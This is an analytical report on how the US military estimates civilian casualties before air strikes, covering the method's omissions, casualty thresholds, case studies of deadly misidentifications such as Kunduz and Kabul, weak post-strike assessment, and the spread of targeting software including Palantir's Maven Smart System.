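Mislabelling a neighbouring building can also badly distort an estimate. The population densities the US military uses are not public, but civilian figures give a sense of the scale. A US energy code for buildings, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.434.513 Occupancy*, allows 75 square feet per person in a school, 275 in an office and 15,000 in a warehouse. At those densities, a building of 12,900 square feet holds about 172 people as a school, 47 as an office and 1 as a warehouse. An analyst who mistook a school for a warehouse would miss more than 99 percent of the people inside, and the low estimate would look reasonable for a warehouse.

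### What the estimate leaves out

Even with every building correctly labelled, the 2015 method does not account for several sources of harm:

- **Passers-by.** This means people in the street, passing cars and anyone else whose presence planners cannot predict with reasonable certainty.
- **Malfunctions and unexpected delivery errors.** The method assumes that weapons and their guidance systems work as designed. It also leaves out changes that crews make to their tactics.
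- **Secondary explosions.** Ammunition or fuel at the target may blow up, and planners cannot consistently predict the damage.
- **Unusual ground.** The tables generally assume rolling terrain and soft soil. The hazard distance on flat, open ground can be significantly larger.

The third omission matters a great deal for the invented compound, because a secondary explosion is likely at a rocket store and might threaten the school more than the bomb does. The 129 casualties don't include anyone harmed that way, so the commander would have to allow for it by judgment. Defense Daily recounts a real case from March 2017, in which a US strike on two snipers in Mosul set off explosives in the building and killed more than 100 civilians.

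The formula also has no term for people who suffer later because a strike cut their electricity or water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat major civilian power lines as protected objects. But if planners cannot avoid damaging one, and nothing else nearby is of concern, the rating is "CDE 5 Low". The casualty estimate would not include patients harmed because their hospital lost power as a result.

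These omissions make it less clear that the method's results are conservative, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe them. Some inputs are conservative, such as rounded-up radii and maximum population densities, but the omissions mostly lower the estimate. Whether a particular estimate is too high or too low depends on which effect is larger, and nobody can tell that from the worksheet.

The drafters caution that a Level 5 estimate must never "be portrayed as a precise 'casualty count'", and require staff to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the measures used to reduce harm. But the final result is still a whole number. A commander may reasonably take "129" as more exact than "probably somewhere between 30 and 200", though the range would better reflect the inputs.

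### The casualty threshold

In the 2015 edition, the analyst compares the casualty estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the threshold in the operation's rules of engagement above which a strike needs higher approval. If the estimates for one or more times of day are at or below the NCV, the rating is "CDE 5 Low" and the strike must take place at one of those times. If every estimate is above the NCV, the rating is "CDE 5 High" and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it.

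With a hypothetical NCV of 10, the strike beside the school would be rated "low" only if it were restricted to night. With an NCV of 150, the daytime strike would also be rated "low", even though it is estimated to cause 129 casualties. At this level, "low" means only that the expected harm is within the limit somebody has set.

That limit has varied widely. Defense Daily traced its origin to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, through an interview with Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who led a drone operations cell at the time. As Gersten tells it, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer blocked the strike because nobody could prove that the four people nearby were not civilians, and Omar escaped. Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree casualty limits in advance, partly so that commanders could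 answer such objections. On this account, the limit was at first meant to give commanders permission to strike at least as much as to protect civilians.

The limit was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, although Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. McDonell wrote in a 2017 opinion article for the Los Angeles Times that the limits differed between regions for political reasons.

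A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily in 2021 that the department had stopped using NCVs in 2018 because it did not find them "effective or useful". The Pentagon also said that the classified edition after 2015 had removed them from the method. The 2015 edition uses the NCV to define "CDE 5 High", so some other rule presumably now decides when a strike needs senior approval. The public record does not show what that rule is or whether a later edition brought a number back.

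### Whether a threshold helps

Critics object first to the delay. Adams (2017), a military officer writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, noted that exceeding the NCV could mean waiting days for a decision when operators had only minutes. But when a strike against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016 needed a higher value, Gersten could phone General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, who agreed "100 times out of 100". Delay therefore seems to have depended on how far up the decision had to go and whether someone senior could be reached quickly.

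Gersten still opposes the NCV, arguing that a fixed number cannot capture a decision that commanders must make quickly and with poor information. The proportionality rule partly supports this argument, since ten casualties may be excessive for one target and lawful for another. Setting different values for different targets addresses some of this problem, but only roughly.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Defense Daily that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires. He also argued that it can backfire by prolonging a war and giving a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. That is possible, but the claim is about a whole campaign, and Deptula gave no estimate of the lives lost to delay. Strikes that might harm civilians were also still possible under a limit of zero, but someone more senior had to approve them.

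Garlasco asked why anyone should trust a threshold that depends on predicted deaths if nobody compares those predictions with actual deaths. This is the most serious of the criticisms, but it applies just as much to a commander who looks at the estimate without a threshold. It is a better argument for checking the estimates than for dropping the threshold.

Supporters value the NCV mainly because it makes commanders stop and discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that nothing compels that discussion without an NCV or something like it. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that such a check matters most in air campaigns, where the people ordering strikes rarely meet the population below. He also said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian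 harm. The article does not present that evidence, and simply comparing campaigns could mislead, because commanders may set low limits where the fighting is already less intense.

Gersten's perfect record of approvals may mean that officers only asked when they had a good case, or that the senior review had become a formality. Telling these apart would require records of the strikes that officers decided not to request because of the limit, and those would be hard to find.

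The case for some threshold looks stronger than the case for none, provided that exceeding it triggers a review and the reviewer can respond in time. But a threshold would do little about misidentified targets. If a school is recorded as a barracks, the estimate of civilian casualties inside is zero, so the strike passes even the strictest NCV.

Garlasco said in 2021 that a broader approach called civilian harm mitigation had replaced the NCV. It covers training, planning, investigations and learning from past strikes. The Pentagon launched a formal strategy for this in 2022, which called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force.

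After the first strikes on Iran, a former civilian protection adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked in *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) whether the military was now accepting more risk to civilians. If there had been an NCV, investigators with access to the rules could have compared that one number with earlier campaigns. Without it, they would have to infer the answer from individual strike decisions.

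## Errors that got through when people did the checking

Automated targeting tools should be compared with human reviewers' actual record. It is easier to establish how the reviewers' worst errors happened than how often they made them.

In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets. They attached it to the first of the five CDE questions, which concerns positive identification (PID) and is the only one that the CDE analyst relies on others to answer. They gave no figures and did not define misidentification.

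### The official figures for planned strikes

The best-known numbers come from Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, who posted a paper on US practice in November 2011. *Guest Post*, his summary for the website Lawfare, gives figures for US Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Civilian casualties occurred in less than 1 percent of the planned operations that followed the CDE method. Failed positive identification caused 70 percent of those incidents, and weapon malfunctions caused 22 percent. In the other 8 percent, a commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate.

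If these figures are right, fewer than 100 of every 10,000 planned strikes harmed civilians, and about 70 percent of those did so because of a failed identification. Most of the harm would then have little to do with the casualty estimates and thresholds that take up most of the rulebook.

The percentages are hard to trace further. McNeal drew on field interviews, training materials, leaked and officially released documents, and press accounts, but neither the Lawfare post nor McNeal's list of findings in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* gives the number of strikes, the years or the particular record behind the figures. McNeal called the paper a draft and hedged its conclusion with "assuming my statistics and description are accurate". The figures may well come from the same internal feedback as the Joint Chiefs' footnote, so the two should not be treated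 as independent confirmation of each other.

The 1 percent figure also leaves out many strikes, because it covers only planned operations in which staff followed the method. McNeal acknowledges that combat does not always allow staff to follow it. Strikes in support of troops under fire are a separate category and are probably more dangerous for civilians. One special operations task force in Afghanistan found that civilian casualties were more likely when aircraft supporting ground troops struck walled compounds.

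The figure can include only harm that the military knew about. Suppose the military noticed one harmful strike in four. A recorded rate of just under 1 percent would then mean a real rate of just under 4 percent.

### The Pentagon's casualty files

A much larger body of evidence became public in December 2021, when the New York Times published *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021). The investigation used the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Azmat Khan had requested 1,390 assessments and sued when Central Command did not provide them.

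In just over 200 of the files, military reviewers had judged a report "credible", meaning the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. They had judged about 1,100 others "non-credible". The newspaper then analysed the assessments together to look for patterns, which military officials admitted they had not done, according to Khan (2021) in *The Civilian Casualty Files*.

Reporters also went to the places the bombs had hit. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, a law article that re-examined the credible files, describe visits to the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. In 35 cases it was possible to find the exact point of impact and interview survivors and witnesses. The causes looked different from the ground:

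| Cause | Cases the military judged credible | Sites the newspaper visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Civilians whom nobody had detected | About a fifth of cases | 37% of credible cases, nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
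| Someone entering the area after the weapon's release | More than half of cases, but 10% of casualties | – |

The shares of deaths and injuries in the last column add up to more than 150 percent because one strike can have several causes. The samples are small, with 17 percent being about 6 of 35 incidents or 10 of 60, so a few more or fewer cases would change the figure noticeably. Reporters could only study places they could find and reach, which may have skewed the sample.

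Even so, these numbers do not fit the claim that most incidents come from misidentification. In the campaign against Islamic State, failure to detect civilians was the more common error, both in the files and on the ground. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. If a family has moved into a building that Islamic State once used, one reviewer might classify a strike on it as misidentification and another as a failure to detect civilians.

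The military's 4 percent is probably too low, though, because its reviewers mostly worked from video of the strike. A reviewer who sees the same blurred figures as the original team has little reason to overturn the identification. Overall, the evidence suggests that wrong beliefs about a place and the people in it caused far more harm than faulty bombs did, but it isn't good enough to show which of the two kinds of wrong belief did more harm.

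The files also can't be used to calculate an error rate per strike, because each file begins with an allegation. They leave out strikes that nobody reported and strikes that a reviewer stopped. According to TRT World's *How flawed US intelligence in Middle East killed civilians for years*, the US military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in the campaign. At the sites they visited, reporters verified nearly twice as many casualties as the military had acknowledged, but nobody knows whether that ratio holds elsewhere.

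### Belgrade, 1999: an embassy at its old address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the coordinates the crew had been given, but the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency a few hundred metres away.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. Intelligence officers had a street address for the agency but not its exact position. They estimated it from the pattern of building numbers on nearby streets, using a technique meant for land navigation, and identified the wrong building.

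Reviewers checked for protected sites nearby, but the embassy had moved in 1996 and the databases they searched still listed its old address in another part of the city. The imagery showed no obvious sign that the building was an embassy. Several reviews therefore passed the target. They all relied on the same outdated address, so another database search would not have caught the error.

American officials had visited the new embassy, so better evidence was available. One intelligence officer also doubted that the building was the procurement headquarters and told colleagues, but no one who heard the doubt stopped the strike. A phone call to a diplomat who had served in Belgrade would have been a more independent check than any of the formal checks.

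### Kunduz, 2015: a hospital on the no-strike list

In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, including staff and patients. MSF had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was correctly recorded on the no-strike list.

General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, gave the military's account that November. The crew had taken off early in response to an urgent call, without a normal briefing or the no-strike information. In flight, a fault cut off the aircraft's video link and electronic messages. The aircraft had also moved away to avoid a possible missile threat, so the coordinates led its sensors to an open field instead of the target, a government building the Taliban had seized. The crew looked for a large building that fitted a spoken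 description and settled on the hospital.

People missed two later chances to correct the error. When the aircraft moved closer, the coordinates pointed to the right building, but the crew trusted the description instead. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. MSF staff telephoned during the attack, but the firing continued for about half an hour in all.

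Of these cases, Kunduz is the strongest argument for automating part of the process. A computer can easily compare one pair of coordinates with a list, a tedious task for a person who has only a minute to do it. An automated check would have helped only if someone had seen the warning and been able to reach the crew in time.

According to Hathaway and Khan, the military disciplined 16 people and concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Campbell told the Senate that US forces would never intentionally target a protected medical facility. His statement addresses intent, but a no-strike list also has to work when a well-intentioned crew mistakes a protected building for its target.

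### Kabul, 2021: ordinary behaviour as evidence of a plot

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans, a US drone strike hit a car arriving at a family home. The driver was an aid worker for a US charity, but the US personnel watching the car believed that he worked for the local branch of Islamic State and was carrying explosives. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children.

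The decision came after drone crews had followed the car for about eight hours. According to Hathaway and Khan, the watchers treated ordinary actions as signs of an attack, including "gingerly loading" a package, stopping at a Taliban checkpoint, and opening and shutting a gate.

How much an observation should count depends on a ratio:

weight = P(observation if the driver is an attacker) ÷ P(observation if the driver is not)

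Almost anyone who drives into a walled yard opens and shuts the gate, so seeing this has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Twenty observations with a ratio of 1 leave the odds where they started. But if watchers treat each one as slightly suspicious, with a ratio of 1.1, twenty of them raise the odds nearly sevenfold (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). Longer surveillance can therefore make a mistaken team more confident without giving it better evidence.

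Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before launch, although he thought this was easy to miss in real time. Several people had watched the feeds, but they had the same pictures and the same warning of an imminent attack, so they were not much of a check on one another.

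The same reasoning appears in a file from Mosul. In September 2015 a strike on two homes killed four civilians, including relatives of a Yale professor. The team had identified the site as an Islamic State coordination centre partly because up to seven men were outside it and some of them opened a gate for cars. Nobody saw weapons, but the reviewers noted that Islamic State fighters often hid theirs. If the absence of visible weapons doesn't count against an identification, looking for weapons can only confirm it.

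People can also misread later evidence as confirming a wrong identification. In another case, a task force north of Raqqa took white bags in a compound for explosive material and struck a truck leaving the compound. The team thought it saw secondary explosions, which seemed to confirm the identification, and then got approval to strike three buildings. Later analysis found no secondary explosions and indicated that the site was probably a cotton gin. The reviewers accepted that two civilians had died but did not recommend a full investigation because they expected no new lessons.

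### When a reviewer objected

Evidence that a check worked is harder to find because a cancelled strike leaves no damage to examine and usually no public record. A lawyer reportedly blocked the strike on Mullah Omar, but the team had identified its target correctly.

The casualty files contain a clearer example of a check that changed a strike. In early 2017, planners were about to bomb a house in Iraq where they believed only Islamic State fighters slept. At first the check worked. Someone saw three children on the roof, and the file went back to the targeting team.

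A day later, the team had added the three children to the casualty worksheet, but it had also reclassified the house as a weapons factory. Hathaway and Khan argue that this more valuable target could justify the expected harm without review by a higher authority. New intelligence could explain the new label, though the timing is suspicious. The strike went ahead, and reporters who later visited found that it had killed 12 civilians. They found no evidence of an Islamic State target there. The sleeping quarters were across the street and had not been damaged.

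In March 2016, planners wanted to bomb a suspected chemical weapons site in a residential part of West Mosul, and surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby. The planners classed the children as "transient", meaning only passing through, and expected a night strike to avoid them. At the validation meeting, one participant argued that the children lived in or beside the compound, citing local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead, and reporters later counted 21 dead from one family.

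The objector's evidence was good, and it was independent of the video because it came from knowledge of how local families live. But the others could overrule the objector without first finding out who was right. Another night of observation might have settled the question.

The best evidence that human review can reduce harm is a change of policy in Afghanistan. After the task force there noticed the pattern in strikes on compounds, its commander restricted the use of air power against them. McNeal reports that civilian casualty incidents then "dramatically declined", and that the international force later applied the lesson across the country. McNeal gives no numbers, and other things may have changed at the same time. Still, unlike better identification, the rule protected families even when soldiers were wrong about who was inside.

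### Reworking a target until the estimate is low

A casualty estimate can also fail because people want a particular answer. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in a strike that the US military had vetted and planned. The team expected no civilian deaths, and its file listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern. The explosives in the factory then blew up, and the blast spread through the surrounding district. The military did not know that displaced families were living there. Military investigators put the death toll as high as 70 and counted 111 destroyed buildings.

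The Air Force's chief of targets told the investigators that staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target just to make the CDE 'executable'", and called this standard practice in the war against Islamic State. Another specialist said that people requesting strikes commonly wanted both to destroy a building completely and to get a "low" rating.

Analysts are supposed to try smaller weapons, and a smaller bomb does threaten fewer neighbours. At Hawija, though, much of the danger came from explosives already in the building, which the method leaves out. The team could therefore lower the estimate by changing the bomb without reducing the largest hazard.

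Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, found a related habit in an investigation of a 2010 US strike on a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. Holder argues that the people involved had already decided the strike was desirable and then worked to make it justifiable under the rules, partly through how they identified weapons and "military aged males" in the vehicles. The rules still shaped what people said and recorded, but they were a much weaker test of whether the convoy was hostile.

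Three strikes from the casualty files allow a comparison of expectations with results:

| Strike | Expectation beforehand | Military finding afterwards | Reporters' finding at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija, June 2015 | No civilian deaths | Up to 70 deaths | – |
| West Mosul, March 2016 | Children only passing through | Credible report of 10 children killed | 21 civilians killed |
| House in Iraq, early 2017 | Three children probably present | One possible child casualty | 12 civilians killed |

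These cases were included because they went badly, so they can't show the average error. But the errors in them were too large for rounding or an imprecise blast radius to explain.

### The military's defence

The Joint Staff wrote in the 2009 briefing, reproduced in *Declaration of Jonathan Manes* (Manes, 2010), that "never before has a nation taken such measures" to reduce civilian casualties, and pointed to weapons tests, computer models and combat observations. President Obama similarly called the campaign in Iraq and Syria "the most precise air campaign in history" in a speech that Democracy Now! (2021) replayed alongside Khan's findings.

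Much of this is probably true. Guided weapons usually land where crews aim them, and few armed forces have published a procedure as detailed as the American one. McNeal's figures imply that planned strikes rarely went wrong when staff had time to follow that procedure. But precision only helps if the aimpoint is right, and in Belgrade the bombs accurately hit the embassy because the aimpoint was wrong.

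McNeal's defence is more careful than the political one. McNeal describes accurate predictions of which rooms a bomb will affect, but concedes that they will not save civilians if the intelligence is wrong about which room the fighters are in. McNeal also argues that critics exaggerate the freedom of drone pilots, who in Afghanistan could decline to release a weapon but could not decide on their own to attack. Air Force leaders repeatedly told pilots that they would not face discipline for returning with their bombs.

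After the casualty files appeared, a Central Command spokesman said that "even with the best technology in the world, mistakes do happen" and that the military tries to learn from them, according to The Vibes' *Pentagon documents reveal ‘deeply flawed’ US air war* (2021). The law offers some support for this position. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that a terrible result does not by itself prove that an attack was unlawful, because proportionality depends on what was expected beforehand.

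Hathaway and Khan respond with the stronger argument that some of these errors were predictable because they kept recurring. A commander might reasonably fail to foresee the first secondary explosion that destroys a neighbourhood, but after several, an estimate of zero beside a bomb factory is harder to defend as reasonable. This argument depends on somebody collecting the earlier results and passing them on.

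### Finding out what happened afterwards

The 2009 briefing lists collateral damage assessment as a product of combat assessment, the stage at which staff judge whether an attack worked. In Iraq and Syria, however, staff mainly assessed whether the weapon had destroyed the target. Nobody was routinely assigned to look for dead civilians, and staff often began looking only when an allegation arrived. Most of the allegations in the files came from Airwars, the monitoring group.

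Reviewers relied heavily on video that crews had recorded for another purpose. The video often lasted only seconds or minutes, and smoke or a roof often hid the people below. Survivors may take much longer to climb out of a collapsed building, and rescuers sometimes waited because they feared a second strike. In more than 1,300 files, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which military officials visited the site and another in which officials directly interviewed survivors or witnesses.

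After the March 2017 strike on two snipers in Mosul killed 105 civilians, investigators visited the site and got much better information than the usual review produces. Defense Daily, citing the inquiry's documents, reports that bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days and that staff had not made even an informal damage estimate just before the strike. The snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops, and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were likely to be in the building. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused the strike if the number of civilians inside had been known.

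Reviews of strikes on Tabqa, Syria, the same month show how little the military could establish about its targets through the ordinary procedure. It had attacked buildings identified as two headquarters, a weapons factory and a police station. The intelligence for one headquarters was a single report, about five months old, that an Islamic State security chief had frequented it. The files on the supposed factory were 10 and 28 months old and described a former bakery, and the supposed police station had been a fire station.

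Reviewers accepted that the strikes on the two headquarters had killed ten civilians. They rejected the allegations about the other two sites for "insufficient evidence". They had no video of the police station strike and only two minutes of footage from the factory, partly hidden by heat and smoke. Calling such a report "non-credible" makes a lack of information sound like a finding that nobody died.

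If a strike's file predicts no civilians, staff have little reason to look for them afterwards, so the worst underestimates may be the least likely to be corrected. A former senior US military official told Khan that, inside the military, "you would almost never know" that a target was wrong.

Investigators could test the method by taking every strike with an estimate of zero, or a random sample of them, and establishing how many civilians each one harmed. They would need to include strikes without allegations, and to use hospital records and interviews as well as video. They could do the same for estimates of 1 to 5 and 6 to 20 to see where the method overestimates or underestimates harm. An occasional error would not discredit it, but commanders would need to know if strikes with an estimate of zero killed an average of two civilians.

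A 2018 study written with Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, found that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". The Joint Staff's own study had called for such a comparison in 2010. Lewis told Defense Daily that calibration could also help commanders by revealing cases in which the method overestimated the danger and ruled out strikes needlessly.

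CNA (2014) proposed reviewing drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan with operational data and tracing civilian deaths to their root causes. In a 2022 assessment ordered by Congress, RAND researchers concluded more broadly that the Pentagon was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to deal with civilian harm.

The casualty files contain few signs that anyone learned from the errors. Fewer than 12 percent of the credible cases led to a full investigation, and only a quarter included any further review, recommendation or lesson. The files record no disciplinary action and one possible violation of the rules of engagement, which concerned the procedure for positive identification.

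The record in Afghanistan is more encouraging. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of civilian casualties caused by the NATO-led force there, reports that the force set up a team to collect data on such incidents, and that the team's work later informed training before deployment. Commanders also restricted air strikes and changed the rules for firing at approaching vehicles. Bagshaw recommends assessing the damage whenever an attack may have hurt civilians, partly so that forces can learn from it.

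So armed forces can measure harm and act on the results, at least when they hold ground near the people affected. This was harder in Syria, where the US had few troops and other groups controlled many of the bombed areas. But limited access was only part of the reason, because reporters reached dozens of sites that military investigators never visited. When Defense Daily asked why estimates had still not been compared with results, Lewis said that nobody inside the Pentagon was championing the work and that it had no dedicated resources.

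## The steps that software now does

The US military gave the arithmetic in collateral damage estimation (CDE) to computers early on, and few of the failures in the casualty files were arithmetic errors. Software now also does work that used to require a person to look at a building and form an opinion about it.

Collateral damage estimation involves four kinds of work. Calculation means drawing a hazard radius, or multiplying floor area by population density. Lookup means searching records, for example to find no-strike entries near a target. Judgement means deciding what a building is or who is probably inside. Workflow means passing a target's file from one person to the next until somebody approves the strike.

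Many of the newer products are decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend or rank options while a person formally decides. One product can do all four kinds of work, so a claim that AI makes strikes safer, or more dangerous, is usually too broad to test.

### Calculation

In the 2015 edition, the latest that is public, the Joint Chiefs of Staff already allowed analysts to apply the method with or without an automated tool. They made the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness responsible for accrediting software that estimates shielding, the protection that walls and intervening buildings give against a weapon. Ordinary line-of-sight software may misrepresent how a warhead and its fuze behave. The method excludes shielded buildings from the casualty estimate, so a flaw in shielding software could remove an occupied house from the count.

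The main calculation program is DCiDE. According to a 2019 Air Force document cited by Defense Daily, the joint community had made it mandatory for estimating collateral damage. Central Command told Defense Daily that such programs "require direct input from trained analysts".

A larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE), has since absorbed DCiDE. In DIEE, a user can locate the target on imagery, measure its coordinates, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and send the finished graphic to the databases, according to *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report on the 2025 fiscal year from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. The developers have updated DCiDE to match the July 2024 edition of the instruction, so it now applies rules that outsiders cannot read.

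Automating the calculation almost certainly prevents some mistakes. In the invented example of the school beside a rocket store, an analyst who types the floor area as 1,290 square feet instead of 12,900 gets an estimate of 13 casualties instead of 129. A program that measures the building from the image avoids that error, and it can also ensure that every analyst uses the latest weapon tables. The data behind those tables are improving. Blast debris was a known gap in 2015. DOT&E reports debris tests that included a munition buried beneath a two-storey building, and the results are going into the methods that DCiDE uses.

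When software takes the measurements, analysts have less reason to look at the image. Someone who measures by hand has to find a building's edges, trace its walls, count its floors and decide what it is made of. That takes several minutes, and in the invented compound the analyst would probably notice the new wall and the second gate along the way. A program that already has the building's outline can draw the radius at once. The size of this effect is unknown because there is no public count of the errors that analysts caught while measuring by hand.

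Exam time limits in the military's training course give a rough idea of how long the arithmetic takes. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) allows students 105 minutes for the practical exam with a calculator and 90 minutes, a seventh less, with an electronic worksheet. A full program like DCiDE presumably saves more time, but the difference suggests that most of an analyst's effort goes into something other than arithmetic.

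The course also includes a one-hour lesson on automated tools. It comes after both exams, and students aren't tested on it because the schools that teach the course don't all have the same software. Graduates can qualify without showing that they would recognise a wrong output. But the exams do test the underlying method, and an analyst who can work out an estimate by hand is better placed to notice an absurd one from the software.

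No one knows whether the programs reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it does not need statistics on how well its estimation aids perform in operations. Larry Lewis, a CNA researcher who has pressed for comparing predicted with actual harm, replied that the statistics are practical and necessary because the two differ. Lewis has the stronger argument, because a program can do the arithmetic correctly and still produce a wrong estimate if its inputs are wrong.

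### Lookup

Searching a list is the work where automation has the clearest case, as the unnoticed hospital coordinates at Kunduz showed.

Palantir, the US data company that builds the Pentagon's main targeting platform, sells a tool called "Collateral Concern Check". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of the tool, which searches within a set distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. The tool always searches the no-strike list, and commanders choose which other data to include, how wide the search is and how many times it runs before a strike.

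This kind of search can find a site only if someone has recorded it in the right place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2015 that automated estimation tools depend on accurate plots of the no-strike list, and they ruled out coordinates taken from certain kinds of coarse imagery. If the hypothetical school is listed in the town centre, two kilometres away, a search out to 500 metres returns nothing, just as it would for an empty field.

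A person doing this step also has to search the imagery for protected buildings missing from the list. If a command treats the step as complete once software finds no match on the list, it skips the imagery search.

Extra data sources could make up for some of this. Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the no-strike list can be out of date, and they suggest adding phone locations, social media posts, and photographs or reports from aid groups. That would be an improvement, since a school's own photographs come from outside the military's records and so don't share their errors. Most of this material is unstructured text, images and video, which would be hard to search by hand. But the customer decides whether to switch these sources on, and a commander in a hurry can leave the search at its minimum.

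### Judgement

Imagery specialists used to decide what a building was. Computer-vision models now do some of this work, marking objects in satellite images or drone video and labeling them, for example, as "vehicle" or "person". A human analyst may still review the label, but instead of forming a view from the image, the analyst now has to decide whether to disagree with one already on the screen.

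The same technology can also help protect civilians. Another Palantir application uses models to detect civilians near a target, and users confirm or reject each detection. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes software that compares the image used for the damage estimate with newer images and reports any differences. It also proposes an alert when people wander into the area while the crew is concentrating on the target.

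If a model wrongly detects a child near a target, the crew loses some time checking, but if it wrongly detects a rocket launcher and a person agrees, people may die. An error rate that would be acceptable for civilian alerts could therefore be far too high for finding targets, even with the same model.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, objects to the common defence that errors in decision-support systems are not critical because a person can correct them. Dorsey argues that this defence leads armed forces to underestimate how much the software shapes the decision, particularly when it selects or nominates the targets. The objection applies much more to judgement than to calculation. An analyst can redo a multiplication, but checking a building's classification requires evidence about the building, and the software may be supplying most of that evidence too.

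### Workflow

For years, the people who handle a target's file copied details between separate programs. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described a process spread over eight or nine systems, "where humans were literally moving detections left and right".

Connecting these systems prevents copying errors, such as a mistyped coordinate, and lets everyone see the same version of the file. It also saves a lot of waiting, though software can't remove all of it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approval for a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. He blamed the rules meant to limit civilian harm rather than a lack of technology.

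Each handover also required someone new to open the file, and that person might notice that the image was old or that the outline looked wrong. If the file now arrives with every earlier step marked as done, the next reviewer has less reason to open it. But workflow software can also enforce a check by requiring evidence rather than only a ticked box. For instance, it can hold a target until an analyst outside the original team has recorded what evidence supports the identification.

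The Pentagon is building more of this software. DOT&E describes a web application called WARPATH that will track targets through production and reduce duplicated effort, as part of a wider push for "targeting at scale". Some duplicated effort is waste, but some may be a second person independently identifying the same target, and the system has too few checks of that kind.

### The Maven Smart System

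The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it, then withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The project now covers several lines of work, and its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a single platform for lookup, judgement and workflow.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the system. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites, and people in the industry told CSIS the number has since grown. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the incoming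 images. Once a user selects one, Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

Maven now also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and help draft possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work at first. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how it could use Claude, the Pentagon told its contractors to remove the model from their Pentagon work. Other AI companies have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them would replace Claude in Maven.

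By March 2026 every US combatant command had the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and the deputy defence secretary had ordered that it become a permanent programme with stable funding. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

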